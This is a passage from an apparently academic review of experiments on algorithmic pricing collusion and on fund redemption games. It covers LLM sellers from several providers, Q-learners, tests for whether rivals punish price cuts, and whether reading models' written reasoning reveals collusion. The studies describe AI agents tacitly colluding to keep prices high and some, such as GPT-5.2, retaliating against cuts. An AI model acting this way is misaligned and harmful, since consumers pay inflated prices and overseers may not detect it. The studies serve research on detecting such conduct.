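Frozen Q-learners also coordinate poorly with each other unless they trained together, which suggests that the difference between the two kinds of algorithm is not the problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same logit market and then switched learning off. The price index was 0.67 within the original pairs but 0.13 when they matched Q-learners from different pairs. It was only 0.22 against a rival that charged the monopoly price in every round. When they forced one seller in an original pair to raise its price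 to the monopoly level for a round, the other responded by cutting its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.

Q-learners misread the LLM's signals, but they also misread those of other Q-learners. The frozen Q-learner and the LLM had a price index of about 0.07, not far from the 0.13 of two Q-learners unfamiliar with each other, so unfamiliarity is enough to explain the result.

Q-learners can also collude without reading signals from rivals they did not train with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion broke down when they matched Q-learners that had trained separately. They then retrained the sellers to set prices based only on their own last price. In some versions of the market, these simpler strategies kept prices high even when the sellers had trained separately.

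The test with the adaptive Q-learner was too short to show much. In Calvano and colleagues' study, trained Q-learners matched with new partners needed tens of thousands of rounds to restore high prices. Keppo and colleagues allowed 1,000. They also report exploration that fades a thousand times faster than in the original study. If they used this rate in training, each Q-learner made only about 250 random choices to fill a table of 3,375 entries, so it may have learned little that was useful against any opponent.

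Other pairings also suggest that different algorithms can coordinate. Bichler and colleagues paired their price-posting LLM agent with a simple rule in the market where the cheapest seller serves everyone. The rule raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a round without sales. From period 3, the LLM matched the rule's price. Each tie split the customers and so counted as a sale, which made the rule raise its price another step. Both sellers reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there for the rest of the run, even though the rule cannot interpret signals either.

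Other rivals brought prices down. Coin betting, a learning algorithm, uses the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. It priced one or two steps below the LLM and took 71 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit. After about 200 periods the LLM stopped charging a high price. Against four standard learning algorithms, the distribution agent took 71 to 72 per cent of profits over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. In an extreme case, Garra added a third firm with random prices to a market with two LLM sellers, and prices fell below the Nash level for that market.

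### More sellers, and models of different sizes

Keppo and colleagues tested groups of three, four and five patient LLM sellers as well. They report that prices were 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level and conclude that collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. However, they measure all three against the Nash price for two sellers. With more sellers, the Nash price falls and the monopoly price rises. The demand formula gives these benchmarks:

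| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Rise over Nash | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, perhaps partly because 2.00 is a round number. Four sellers raised prices above the Nash level by about as much as two sellers did. The conclusion also holds for four and five sellers, although their price index is lower. Even five sellers did not come close to competing. The table gives the lowest of their five prices in round 1,000, so their average price was higher.

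Coordination also took longer in larger groups. Groups of two sellers took 195 rounds on average to meet the stopping rule, groups of three took 208, and groups of four took 542. Groups of five never met it. The rule is stricter with more sellers, since every pair of prices has to stay within 5 per cent.

A difference in model size hardly affected prices. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.78, or 21 per cent above the Nash price, although agreement took 458 rounds instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because it kept its price steadier while the smaller one experimented. But the larger model ended up charging about 1.75 and the smaller about 1.80, so the larger one earned roughly 15 per cent more. Developers trained both models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment is a weak test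 of what happens when rival firms use unrelated models.

### Four providers in one market

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and DeepSeek Flash. Lee switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level. More capable models from the same companies may behave differently from these small ones.

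Each market had four sellers and the same demand formula as before. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, with a table of the last 20 periods and the model's short notes to itself. Lee ran all four single-model markets, all six markets with two sellers from each of two models, and one market with one seller from each of the four models. Each of these eleven markets had 20 runs of 200 periods. The figures below cover the last 50 periods of each run, and a run counts as settled if at least one seller changed its price in no more than five of them.

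| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
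| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In markets with only one kind of seller, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from joint monopoly, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. The DeepSeek figure is an average of two outcomes. Half of the runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled at higher prices.

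### Why GPT's low profits are not competition

GPT sellers earned less than the Nash profit, but their average price was well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices rose to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 runs and fell below cost in two. At a price of 3.00, each seller earns 0.034, less than half the Nash profit of 0.082, because only about 7 per cent of customers buy anything, compared with 76 per cent at the monopoly price. On average, customers were slightly worse off than they would be under a joint monopoly.

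According to Lee, the GPT sellers' notes contain no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices. This rule keeps prices close together but doesn't favor any price level, so the market follows whichever seller moved last. Prices can therefore rise without a plan to collude, and a seller that never checks its profit can't detect when the price has gone too high.

### How one model affects the whole market

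Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Over the first 30 periods, both changed their prices often, lowering them towards their rivals' prices. After that, Gemini changed its price in only 8 per cent of periods and Claude in 3 per cent, and each responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five. The prices reached in the first 30 periods therefore tended to last.

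For this reason, a model that starts with high prices can raise prices for everyone. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82 and the profit index from 0.24 to 0.73. Claude started with lower prices and had less influence. Replacing two DeepSeek sellers with Claude sellers raised the average price to only 1.56.

Lee calls Gemini an anchor and emphasises that mixing it with Claude or with DeepSeek gave a higher profit index than the average of the corresponding single-model markets. The improvement with Claude is less worrying because the average price fell, from 2.29 with Gemini alone to 2.08. Profits still rose because four of the 20 Gemini-only runs had frozen at 3.00, far too high to be profitable, and adding Claude, which opened lower, mostly prevented this. The statistical evidence for the individual mixtures is also weak.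 None of the seven differences in profit remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for testing seven at once, though the drop in the market with one of each model remains significant in a second test.

Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Gemini-only markets settled in 19 of 20 runs, but two GPT sellers were enough to unsettle Gemini. GPT sellers kept making small moves towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals responded to these moves as new information, which prompted GPT to move again. Mixing different models did not by itself cause this disruption, since mixtures without GPT settled about as often as the single-model markets.

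### The price leader's smaller share

When two models shared a market, DeepSeek consistently earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that kept prices profitably high.

In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At these prices, each Gemini seller earns 0.167 and each DeepSeek seller 0.197. The DeepSeek sellers earn more because they benefit from Gemini's high price and also win customers by charging 0.06 less. A patient seller that leads a myopic one faces the same problem. Lee points to older theories of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price up by selling less and the followers take the extra sales.

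Gemini's leading looks more like inertia than a calculated sacrifice. A single Gemini seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have raised its profit to 0.187 if the others had kept their prices unchanged. The risk was modest, because DeepSeek sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about 31 per cent of the time. In the market with one of each model, the order was slightly different, with Claude just ahead of DeepSeek, but Gemini was again third.

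### Does diversity lower prices?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different comparisons. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed market with a market of two patient, well-informed LLMs, which shows what happens when a less collusive seller replaces a more collusive one. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets, which comes closer to isolating the effect of diversity.

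By Lee's standard, unequal patience has almost no effect of its own in the study by Keppo and colleagues. Two patient sellers charged 1.80 and two myopic sellers charged 1.47, an average of 1.64, while a mixed pair charged 1.62. With GPT-5-mini, however, the mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the average of 1.68 for the two matched pairs. Unequal data cannot be checked this way because Keppo and colleagues did not run a pair in which neither seller had the other's prices.

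Pairing with a Q-learner lowered prices below what either kind of seller achieves with its usual partner. Two Q-learners that were not trained together also fail to keep prices high, so a trained Q-learner needs a familiar rival to do so. A different kind of seller would be unfamiliar, but so would a new competitor using the same software.

Lee's results look more favourable to diversity when measured by prices rather than profits. The average profit index was 0.31 across all mixed runs and 0.40 across all single-model runs, an insignificant difference. Yet in all seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than the average across the single-model markets of the models involved. The gap was only 0.02 for Gemini and Claude but 0.67 for the market with one of each model. Part of this reflects GPT's very high prices on its own, which mixing brought down, but customers would still have paid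 less in the mixed markets.

Studies of other markets do not consistently find that diversity among sellers reduces collusion. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which firms chose quantities, and pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of identical models. For algorithms other than LLMs, Carissimo and colleagues conclude that differences in pricing technology can even increase collusion. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage firms to use different algorithms. That would help if the added algorithms set lower prices or cannot coordinate with the others, but one that starts with a high price and then stops adjusting it could make matters worse.

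### German petrol stations

Evidence from real firms is harder to obtain because they seldom disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of the same researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The signs of adoption were more frequent price changes, faster reactions to competitors, and different responses to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, as happened at about 20 per cent of stations.

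Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from headquarters. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent overall, but not at stations that had no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in areas where none had.

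Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms, but the data cannot show that because, as Clark and Ershov point out, nobody observed whether neighbouring stations used the same software. In markets where only some stations adopted algorithms, human managers may well have set prices at the others. Werner's two-firm experiment likewise found no significant difference in prices when an algorithm replaced one person. The petrol station data therefore support the claim that every local rival has to use an algorithm before margins rise, but they don't show whether it has to be the same one.

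Where all stations had adopted, they became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to respond to an increase. Strategic complementarity alone would lead a station to follow its rivals' increases as well as their cuts, so this asymmetry is some evidence that the stations were punishing price cuts.

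## Testing whether high prices are enforced

The researchers who studied German petrol stations could only observe how stations reacted to price cuts that happened to occur. In a simulated market, researchers can force one seller to cut its price and see whether its rival punishes the cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners.

A high price alone does not show that a rival would punish a cut. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes two firms that care only about current profit and choose their pricing algorithms independently, yet end up raising prices together to the collusive level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can settle permanently on a high price using strategies without punishment. Customers overpay either way, and Bichler and colleagues cite the view that the harm comes from high prices, whatever strategies produce them. But the remedy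 depends on the cause. A better learning method may bring prices down if sellers have failed to notice that a price cut would be profitable, but if rivals do punish cuts, a better learner would have good reason to keep its price high.

### Cutting a price in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by copying a market while it is running, including each seller's history and notes and the random draws to come. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single period, either by 10 per cent or to the price that would earn it the most in that period. They then let both markets continue and compare the rival's prices in the two.

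Comparing the market with a copy without the price cut improves on the original test of Calvano and colleagues, because a language model might have changed its price even without the cut. The copies do not match perfectly. When Tran and Yu made copies without forcing any change, the replies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls to models on their own server, but in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls to OpenAI's models. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

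For example, suppose two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' logit market both charge 1.81 and earn 0.328 each. In the copy, one of them charges 1.63 for one period, earns 0.367, a gain of 0.039, and then returns to 1.81. Whether the cut was worthwhile depends on what the rival charges in the next period. In the table, both sellers are assumed to charge 1.81 after that period, and the discount factor is 0.95.

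| Rival's reaction | Rival's next price | Response per unit of cut | Cutter's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Adjusts as a seller maximising current profit would | 1.73 | 0.43 | about 0 |
| Matches the cut | 1.63 | 1 | −0.054 |

The middle row is the benchmark, which reflects strategic complementarity alone. Tran and Yu calculate that a seller maximising current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a rival's cut, depending on the starting prices and the size of the cut. They count a response as punishment only if it is significantly larger than this and the cut is unprofitable. The size of the response is more informative than the cut's profitability, since the cutter in the middle row also gains nothing.

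By this definition, a seller that copies its rival's last price can enforce a high price, even without intending to. To check that the test detects punishment, Tran and Yu instructed one language model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price for one period. The model lowered its price by 1.72 units for each unit its rival cut, and the rival lost money by cutting.

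### Placebos and a change of currency

Tran and Yu added two checks. The first uses placebos, agents with no reason to collude. A typical placebo has the same prompt as the ordinary seller, except that it must maximise profit in the current period only. If the placebo behaves like the ordinary seller, the seller's behaviour is not evidence of collusion.

The second check multiplies every amount of money in the market by ten. The Nash price becomes 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25, but the price index of any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, stays the same. If a seller follows a rule of thumb, its index may change. For example, a seller that always charges its cost plus 0.50 has an index of 0.06 in the original market, where its price is 1.50, and −0.94 in the rescaled market, where its price is 10.50. Passing this check does not prove that a seller has a strategy, because one that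 always charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in both markets.

### Q-learners in pricing and in trading

In the pricing game, Q-learners passed the test for punishment. When one Q-learner cut its price, its rival's price fell by 1.30 for each unit of the cut, well above the benchmark, and the cut was unprofitable.

A seller can also deviate for longer than one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fixed the strategies of 1,024 trained pairs and calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each seller. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. At least one seller could gain in all but one pair. Calvano and colleagues had found that suboptimal play reduced profits by only 0.2 per cent on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier check, which,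 as they read it, considered only single price changes. They also used a different training schedule, but the average gain was still 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

They also doubt that the return to high prices after a cut reflects a strategy. Prices return to the same pattern after any disturbance in 89 per cent of pairs, much as in the original study. When they matched the sellers with an opponent that starts at a cooperative price and punishes any cut forever, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it within four periods.

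Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's conclusion that the sellers have no punishment mechanism is broader than their results support. The rival's reaction makes the simplest price cut unprofitable, which is what Tran and Yu mean by enforcement, but it is too weak to make the high price an equilibrium.

Tran and Yu also tested Q-learners in the Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information. In each period, two traders learn what an asset is worth and place orders, while other people trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets a higher price when the total is larger. If both traders placed smaller orders, each would earn about an eighth more than in the Nash equilibrium. Their orders are strategic substitutes, because when one trader orders more, the price moves against the other, whose best response is to order less, whereas retaliating would mean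 ordering more.

The Q-learners restrained their trading to a point 86 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the cartel level. But when Tran and Yu forced one to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23 per cent of a period's Nash profit. Traders that ignored the future restrained their trading even more, which rules out the threat of punishment as the cause. Random orders from other people sometimes make a large order look unprofitable, and a learner that stops placing it never learns that it is profitable on average. The restraint disappeared when the learners updated their estimates for all possible orders in every period, which also removes high prices among sellers without memory.

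Punishment is also harder in this market. A trader that sees only the total cannot easily tell its rival's larger order from random trading.

### Training language models against different rivals

Tran and Yu also trained small language models in the pricing game itself by reinforcement learning, mostly with a method called GRPO. The model plays a group of sessions, and training makes a price more likely if it earned more than the group's average. The credit for a price includes discounted profits from later periods, so a model can in principle learn that punishing a rival is profitable.

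Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged so much that it earned only 13 per cent of the Nash profit, and it ignored its rival. What it learned depended on its training partner. Tran and Yu tested each trained model against a copy of itself:

| Training partner | Price against a copy | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
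|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0 | No, prices are already near Nash |
| A rival that copies its last price | 2.00 | 0 | Yes, in all three runs |
| A rival that cheats | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | 1 in those seven | No in four of the seven |

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50. It kept that markup when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, although the Nash markup was then 4.73. It learned a similar markup when training gave no weight to future profits. Since neither copy regularly undercut the other, the model had no chance to learn how to react to price cuts.

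The second partner always charged what the model had charged in the previous period, so a price cut by the model won customers for only one period. The model learned to avoid this punishment by staying near the monopoly price, but it did not learn to punish price cuts itself because the partner never cut first.

The third partner, the cheater, charged the monopoly price but from the third period on cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The model could stop the cuts for ten periods by starting a price war, which it did by answering with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's price. A war cost 27 per cent of a period's Nash profit, but a seller that answered every cut this way would have earned 5 per cent more over a session than with the best alternative. The model did not learn to do this in any of the nine runs. It learned instead to match the cheater's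 last price, which was immediately profitable because the cheater soon returned to the monopoly price.

### The same profit with and without enforcement

The first pair of sellers is two copies of the model trained against the copying rival, and the second is two copies from a run trained against the cheater that held its price. Both pairs charge 2.00, and each seller earns 0.333 a period, 1.5 times the Nash profit. If one seller cuts its price to 1.80, it earns 0.421 in that period, a gain of 0.088. In the first pair, the rival keeps charging 2.00 and the cutter keeps its gain. In the second pair, the rival charges 1.80 in the next period. If the cutter has gone back to 2.00 by then, it earns 0.237, which is 0.097 less than before the cut.

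The two pairs look identical unless a seller cuts its price. Estimating how one seller's price depends on the other's last price, as Fish and colleagues did, would not tell them apart either, because the prices hardly vary. Tran and Yu also put one model of each kind in the same market, where both charged 2.00. A seller that cut its price lost about half a period's Nash profit when its rival was the model trained against the cheater, and gained 0.40 of a period's Nash profit when its rival was the other model.

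The enforcement is weak, however. Each copy follows the other's last price, so after a cut the two sellers can take turns being the cheaper one. The first cutter then alternately gains 0.088 and loses 0.097, which makes the cut unprofitable only if the discount factor is above about 0.91. The cut is profitable over the nine periods that Tran and Yu count, which contain five gains and four losses, but it would be unprofitable at their discount factor of 0.95 if the alternation continued forever.

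A small price cut is profitable even when the rival matches it, because the price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.93 and both sellers earn more if they both lower their prices slightly. In Tran and Yu's tests, cuts of 20 per cent were unprofitable but cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, so the pair is not in equilibrium.

The result also varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In two of the nine runs, the copies priced at or below cost for long stretches. The other seven held a high price, and four of those enforced it against a 10 per cent cut, two of them only narrowly. With only nine runs, the true share that would enforce a high price could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, two of the four enforcing pairs mostly fell to cost, so their behaviour depended partly on the particular numbers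 used. Other models trained with GRPO against the same cheater enforced high prices in three of nine runs. The largest had 4 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might give different results.

### Why the models never learned the price war

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cut. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tried one in at most 1.5 per cent of their replies. Matching the rival's price was easier to discover because the prompt listed the rival's last price but did not include the price needed for a war.

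Tran and Yu confirmed this explanation by replacing one reply in ten with a price war during training and crediting the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start wars on its own in 30 to 58 per cent of its replies to a price cut. But in three of the four, copies of the model started wars only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. At 2.00, the price where they usually settled, they matched a 10 per cent cut once, and the cut was still profitable.

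Q-learners try every price at random, and 49 out of 50 learned to respond with a price war when a rival undercut the high price. They needed 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With about the same amount of experience as the language models, only one in 50 Q-learners learned to respond this way.

Other training methods may teach language models to adapt their response to the other player's behavior. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Advantage Alignment, a method designed to influence how the other player behaves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated with copies of itself and with a player that always cooperates, but defected against one that always defects. That game has only two actions, so a model is far more likely to discover punishment by chance than in a market where it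 can charge any price.

### Models that only follow a prompt

Tran and Yu tested nine language models as sellers without further training and found punishment in only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Six open-weight models, run with Tran and Yu's own prompt, had average price indices between 0.26 and 2.02. Some of these indices look collusive, but they mostly changed with the scale of the currency. The index for Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.85 to −0.09 when all amounts were multiplied by ten. Qwen3-32B followed its rival's price cuts by more than the benchmark, but so did its placebo version, which was told to ignore future profits.

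The other three models used the prompt from Fish and colleagues. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, priced close to the Nash level. A placebo version of gpt-oss-20b set its price 0.21 lower for each unit its rival's last price was lower, about twice GPT-4's response in the original study. This confirms that a link between a model's price and its rival's last price in ordinary play is not evidence of punishment.

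GPT-5.2 fully matched a forced 10 per cent price cut. Its response was 1.01 per unit, compared with a benchmark of 0.37 and a placebo response of 0.45. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 responds to price cuts, since the response was above 0.77 even in the most cautious analysis, which treats each of the eight sessions as a single observation. The evidence that it enforces a *high* price is much weaker. Only two of the sessions settled at cartel-like prices between the Nash and monopoly levels. Another settled far above the monopoly price, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level.

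Tran and Yu tested those two sessions again, with six cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts in full, and the cuts lost money. But Tran and Yu had picked the sessions after seeing their prices, and the six cuts in each session are not independent. In one of the two sessions, they also gave the rival model the same history and notes but told it to maximise only current profit. Over four cuts, its response fell to 0.40 per unit of the cut, about what a seller maximising current profit would do. The model therefore seems to have matched the cuts because it took future profit into account. The cuts lost just as much money under the changed instruction, partly because the cutter's own later prices also changed, so this conclusion rests only on the size of the response.

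No prompted model punished its rival in the Kyle market unless Tran and Yu told it to. Two of 140 tests showed a significant reaction, no more than chance would produce. Measuring outcomes alone would again have been misleading. Two Qwen3-8B traders appeared far more competitive than the Nash equilibrium when there was little random trading, and more restrained than a cartel when there was four times as much. Their orders barely changed between the two cases, although the best order grows in proportion to the amount of random trading.

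### Writing about price wars

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, compared with 2 per cent for its placebo. One of GPT-5.2's plans contained the rule "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and in this case its behaviour in the tests matched what it had written.

Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of its responses, but it reacted to price cuts no more strongly than a seller maximising current profit. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other messages, about four fifths of the messages they analysed proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the traders did not respond when one of them deviated. Q-learners, however, punish price cuts without writing anything. The price-war sentences that Fish and colleagues found in GPT-4's plans are therefore weak evidence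 of punishment, though they are a reason to test for it.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether written reasoning reveals high profits. They ran nine language models in the two-firm logit market and compared the causes and effects each model wrote about with the statistical relationships in its actual prices, sales and profits. GPT-5's reasoning matched best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, and its profit index was 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 and had a profit index of 0.98. Across the nine models, the accuracy of the reasoning was not significantly related to the sellers' profits.

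Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough by itself to detect collusion, but their results are more encouraging than that suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a reader could have noticed the cooperation. The open-weight models never used cooperative language, and most earned less than the Nash profit. Lee and Park measured collusion by profit and did not force price cuts, so they cannot tell whether the models that wrote about cooperation would have punished a rival for undercutting them.

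## A fund redemption game with known fundamentals

In the redemption game from the first section, a run and no run can both be equilibria. Anand and colleagues tested which equilibrium Q-learners and LLM agents reach. When all investors know the fundamental θ and the fund cannot default, the Q-learners all make the same choice, while copies of a single language model often make different choices.

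### Where the fund has two equilibria

The game is based on a 2010 model of mutual-fund withdrawals by Chen, Goldstein and Jiang. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 are active and choose between staying and redeeming for 1, while the other 20 always stay. If W of the others redeem, an investor who stays receives

(50 − (1 + λ)W) / (50 − W) × 2θ.

Here λ measures how illiquid the assets are. At the main value of 0.25, the fund sells assets worth 1.25 for each redemption.

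Staying pays the most when nobody else redeems. The fraction is then 1 and staying pays 2θ, which is less than 1 whenever θ is below 0.5. In that range, every investor should redeem whatever the others do.

In the worst case, all 29 other active investors redeem. The fund sells 36.25 of its 50 units of assets, which leaves 13.75 for the remaining 21 investors, or 0.655 each. Staying then pays 1.31θ, which is more than 1 when θ is above 21/27.5, or about 0.764 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77). Every investor should stay when θ is above this bound.

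Between 0.5 and 0.764, an investor should stay if enough others stay and redeem if enough others redeem. The last column of the table gives the number of other investors redeeming at which staying and redeeming pay the same.

| θ | Staying pays, if nobody else redeems | Staying pays, if all 29 others redeem | Break-even number of redeemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 8.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 13.3 |
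| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 20.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 24.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 26.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 28.6 |

The cost of selling assets creates this middle region. If λ were zero, the fraction would always be 1, one investor's redemption would not hurt the others, and the two bounds would meet at 0.5. When λ is 0.25, all investors do better in the middle region if everyone stays, so any redemptions there count as fragility.

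### Thirty learners and thirty calls to a language model

The Q-learning investors use the short update rule from the first section, which averages past payoffs at each θ and ignores future payoffs. Anand and colleagues report that each investor experiments about 100,000 times in 500,000 training episodes. They repeated the whole training 25 times.

Each LLM investor is a separate call to DeepSeek R1-0528, with the same prompt and the temperature (which controls randomness) set to zero. Anand and colleagues chose this model partly because they could read its full reasoning. The fundamental takes 25 evenly spaced values from 0.4 to 1.

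Anand and colleagues first tested each kind of agent as the only active investor. Both kinds switched from redeeming to staying at about 0.5, as they should when no other investor can hurt them. Any differences between the two kinds with thirty active investors therefore come from how the agents respond to one another.

With thirty investors, both kinds of investor still follow the theory outside the middle region. They all redeem when θ is below 0.5 and all stay when it is above the upper bound. Inside the middle region, the Q-learners all redeem up to 0.55 and all stay from the next value upwards, with the same result in repeated runs. They therefore reach the better equilibrium at eight of the ten values strictly inside the region. At the other two, 0.525 and 0.55, they collect 1 each, although staying together would have paid 1.05 and 1.10 respectively.

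At the same θ, some LLM investors redeem and others stay. When they split this way, some of them would have done better with the other choice. For example, if ten of the thirty redeem at θ = 0.55, each of the ten would have received 1.04 by staying. If twenty redeem, the ten who stay receive 0.92 each and would have done better to redeem.

### Why the learners switch near 0.558

Anand and colleagues compare the Q-learners to a "level-1" reasoner, a player who picks the best reply on the assumption that everyone else chooses at random. If each of the other 29 investors independently redeems with probability 1/2, the number of redeemers follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 14.5, and the expected value of the fraction in the payoff formula is 0.896. Staying and redeeming pay the same when 0.896 × 2θ = 1, or θ = 0.558.

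Q-learners do not reason about others, but their training could produce the same cutoff. At the start, all thirty investors choose almost entirely at random, so each learns what staying pays when the other 29 choose that way. At θ = 0.55, staying pays 0.985 on average, slightly less than redeeming, and at 0.575 it pays 1.03, which is more than redeeming. As exploration fades, investors begin to act on these estimates. At 0.55, more of them redeem, which makes staying even less attractive, until all of them redeem. At 0.575, the same complementarity leads all of them to stay.

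If this account is right, the cutoff depends on how the algorithm explores as well as on the fund. Raising the probability of "stay" during exploration to three in four would lower the cutoff to about 0.523. Anand and colleagues did not test this, but doing so would be a simple way to find out whether early random play decides the outcome.

### Is this risk dominance?

Anand and colleagues say that the level-1 cutoff coincides with the criterion for the risk-dominant equilibrium. That is true with two players but not, in general, with thirty. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, compared several rules for choosing between the safe and the risky equilibrium with any number of players. The rules all agree for two players but in general all differ for more than two.

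Each rule amounts to a different belief about the other players. Resistance dominance, a rule from Güth and Kalkofen, corresponds to the level-1 belief that each of the others decides by a separate coin toss. A second rule treats every number of redeemers from 0 to 29 as equally likely. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call this kind of belief Laplacian. It gives the equilibrium cutoff when investors see θ only through private signals. A third rule, also from Güth, selects the equilibrium from which players would lose more by deviating. Here, that amounts to expecting the others either all to stay or all to redeem, with equal probability. With only one other player, the three beliefs are identical.

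Harsanyi and Selten's own definition of risk dominance has two steps. First, suppose each player believes that the others will all stay with probability z and will otherwise all redeem, and chooses the best reply to that belief. An observer does not know z, so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, independently for each player. At θ = 0.575, a player stays only if z is above 0.62, so the observer expects each player to stay with a probability of 38 per cent. The second step is to find the best reply to opponents who each stay with that probability. Staying against them pays 0.985, which is less than redeeming pays, so the risk-dominant choice at θ = 0.575 is to redeem.

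Applied to this fund, the four rules give these cutoffs:

| Belief about the other 29 investors | Cutoff for θ | Choice at 0.575 |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0.558 | Stay |
| Every number of redeemers is equally likely | 0.572 | Stay |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.579 | Redeem |
| All stay or all redeem, with equal chances | 0.604 | Redeem |

The first, second and fourth beliefs all imply an average of 14.5 redeemers and differ only in how much the number can vary. With separate coins, the number is between 9 and 20 about 98 per cent of the time. Wider variation makes staying less attractive because each additional redemption does more damage than the one before.

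The Q-learners stay at 0.575, so they do not follow risk dominance in Harsanyi and Selten's sense. Their behaviour fits both the coin-toss rule and the equal-likelihood rule, because both cutoffs lie between the neighbouring test values of 0.55 and 0.575. The agreement with 0.558 is therefore less precise than Anand and colleagues' four-digit figure implies.

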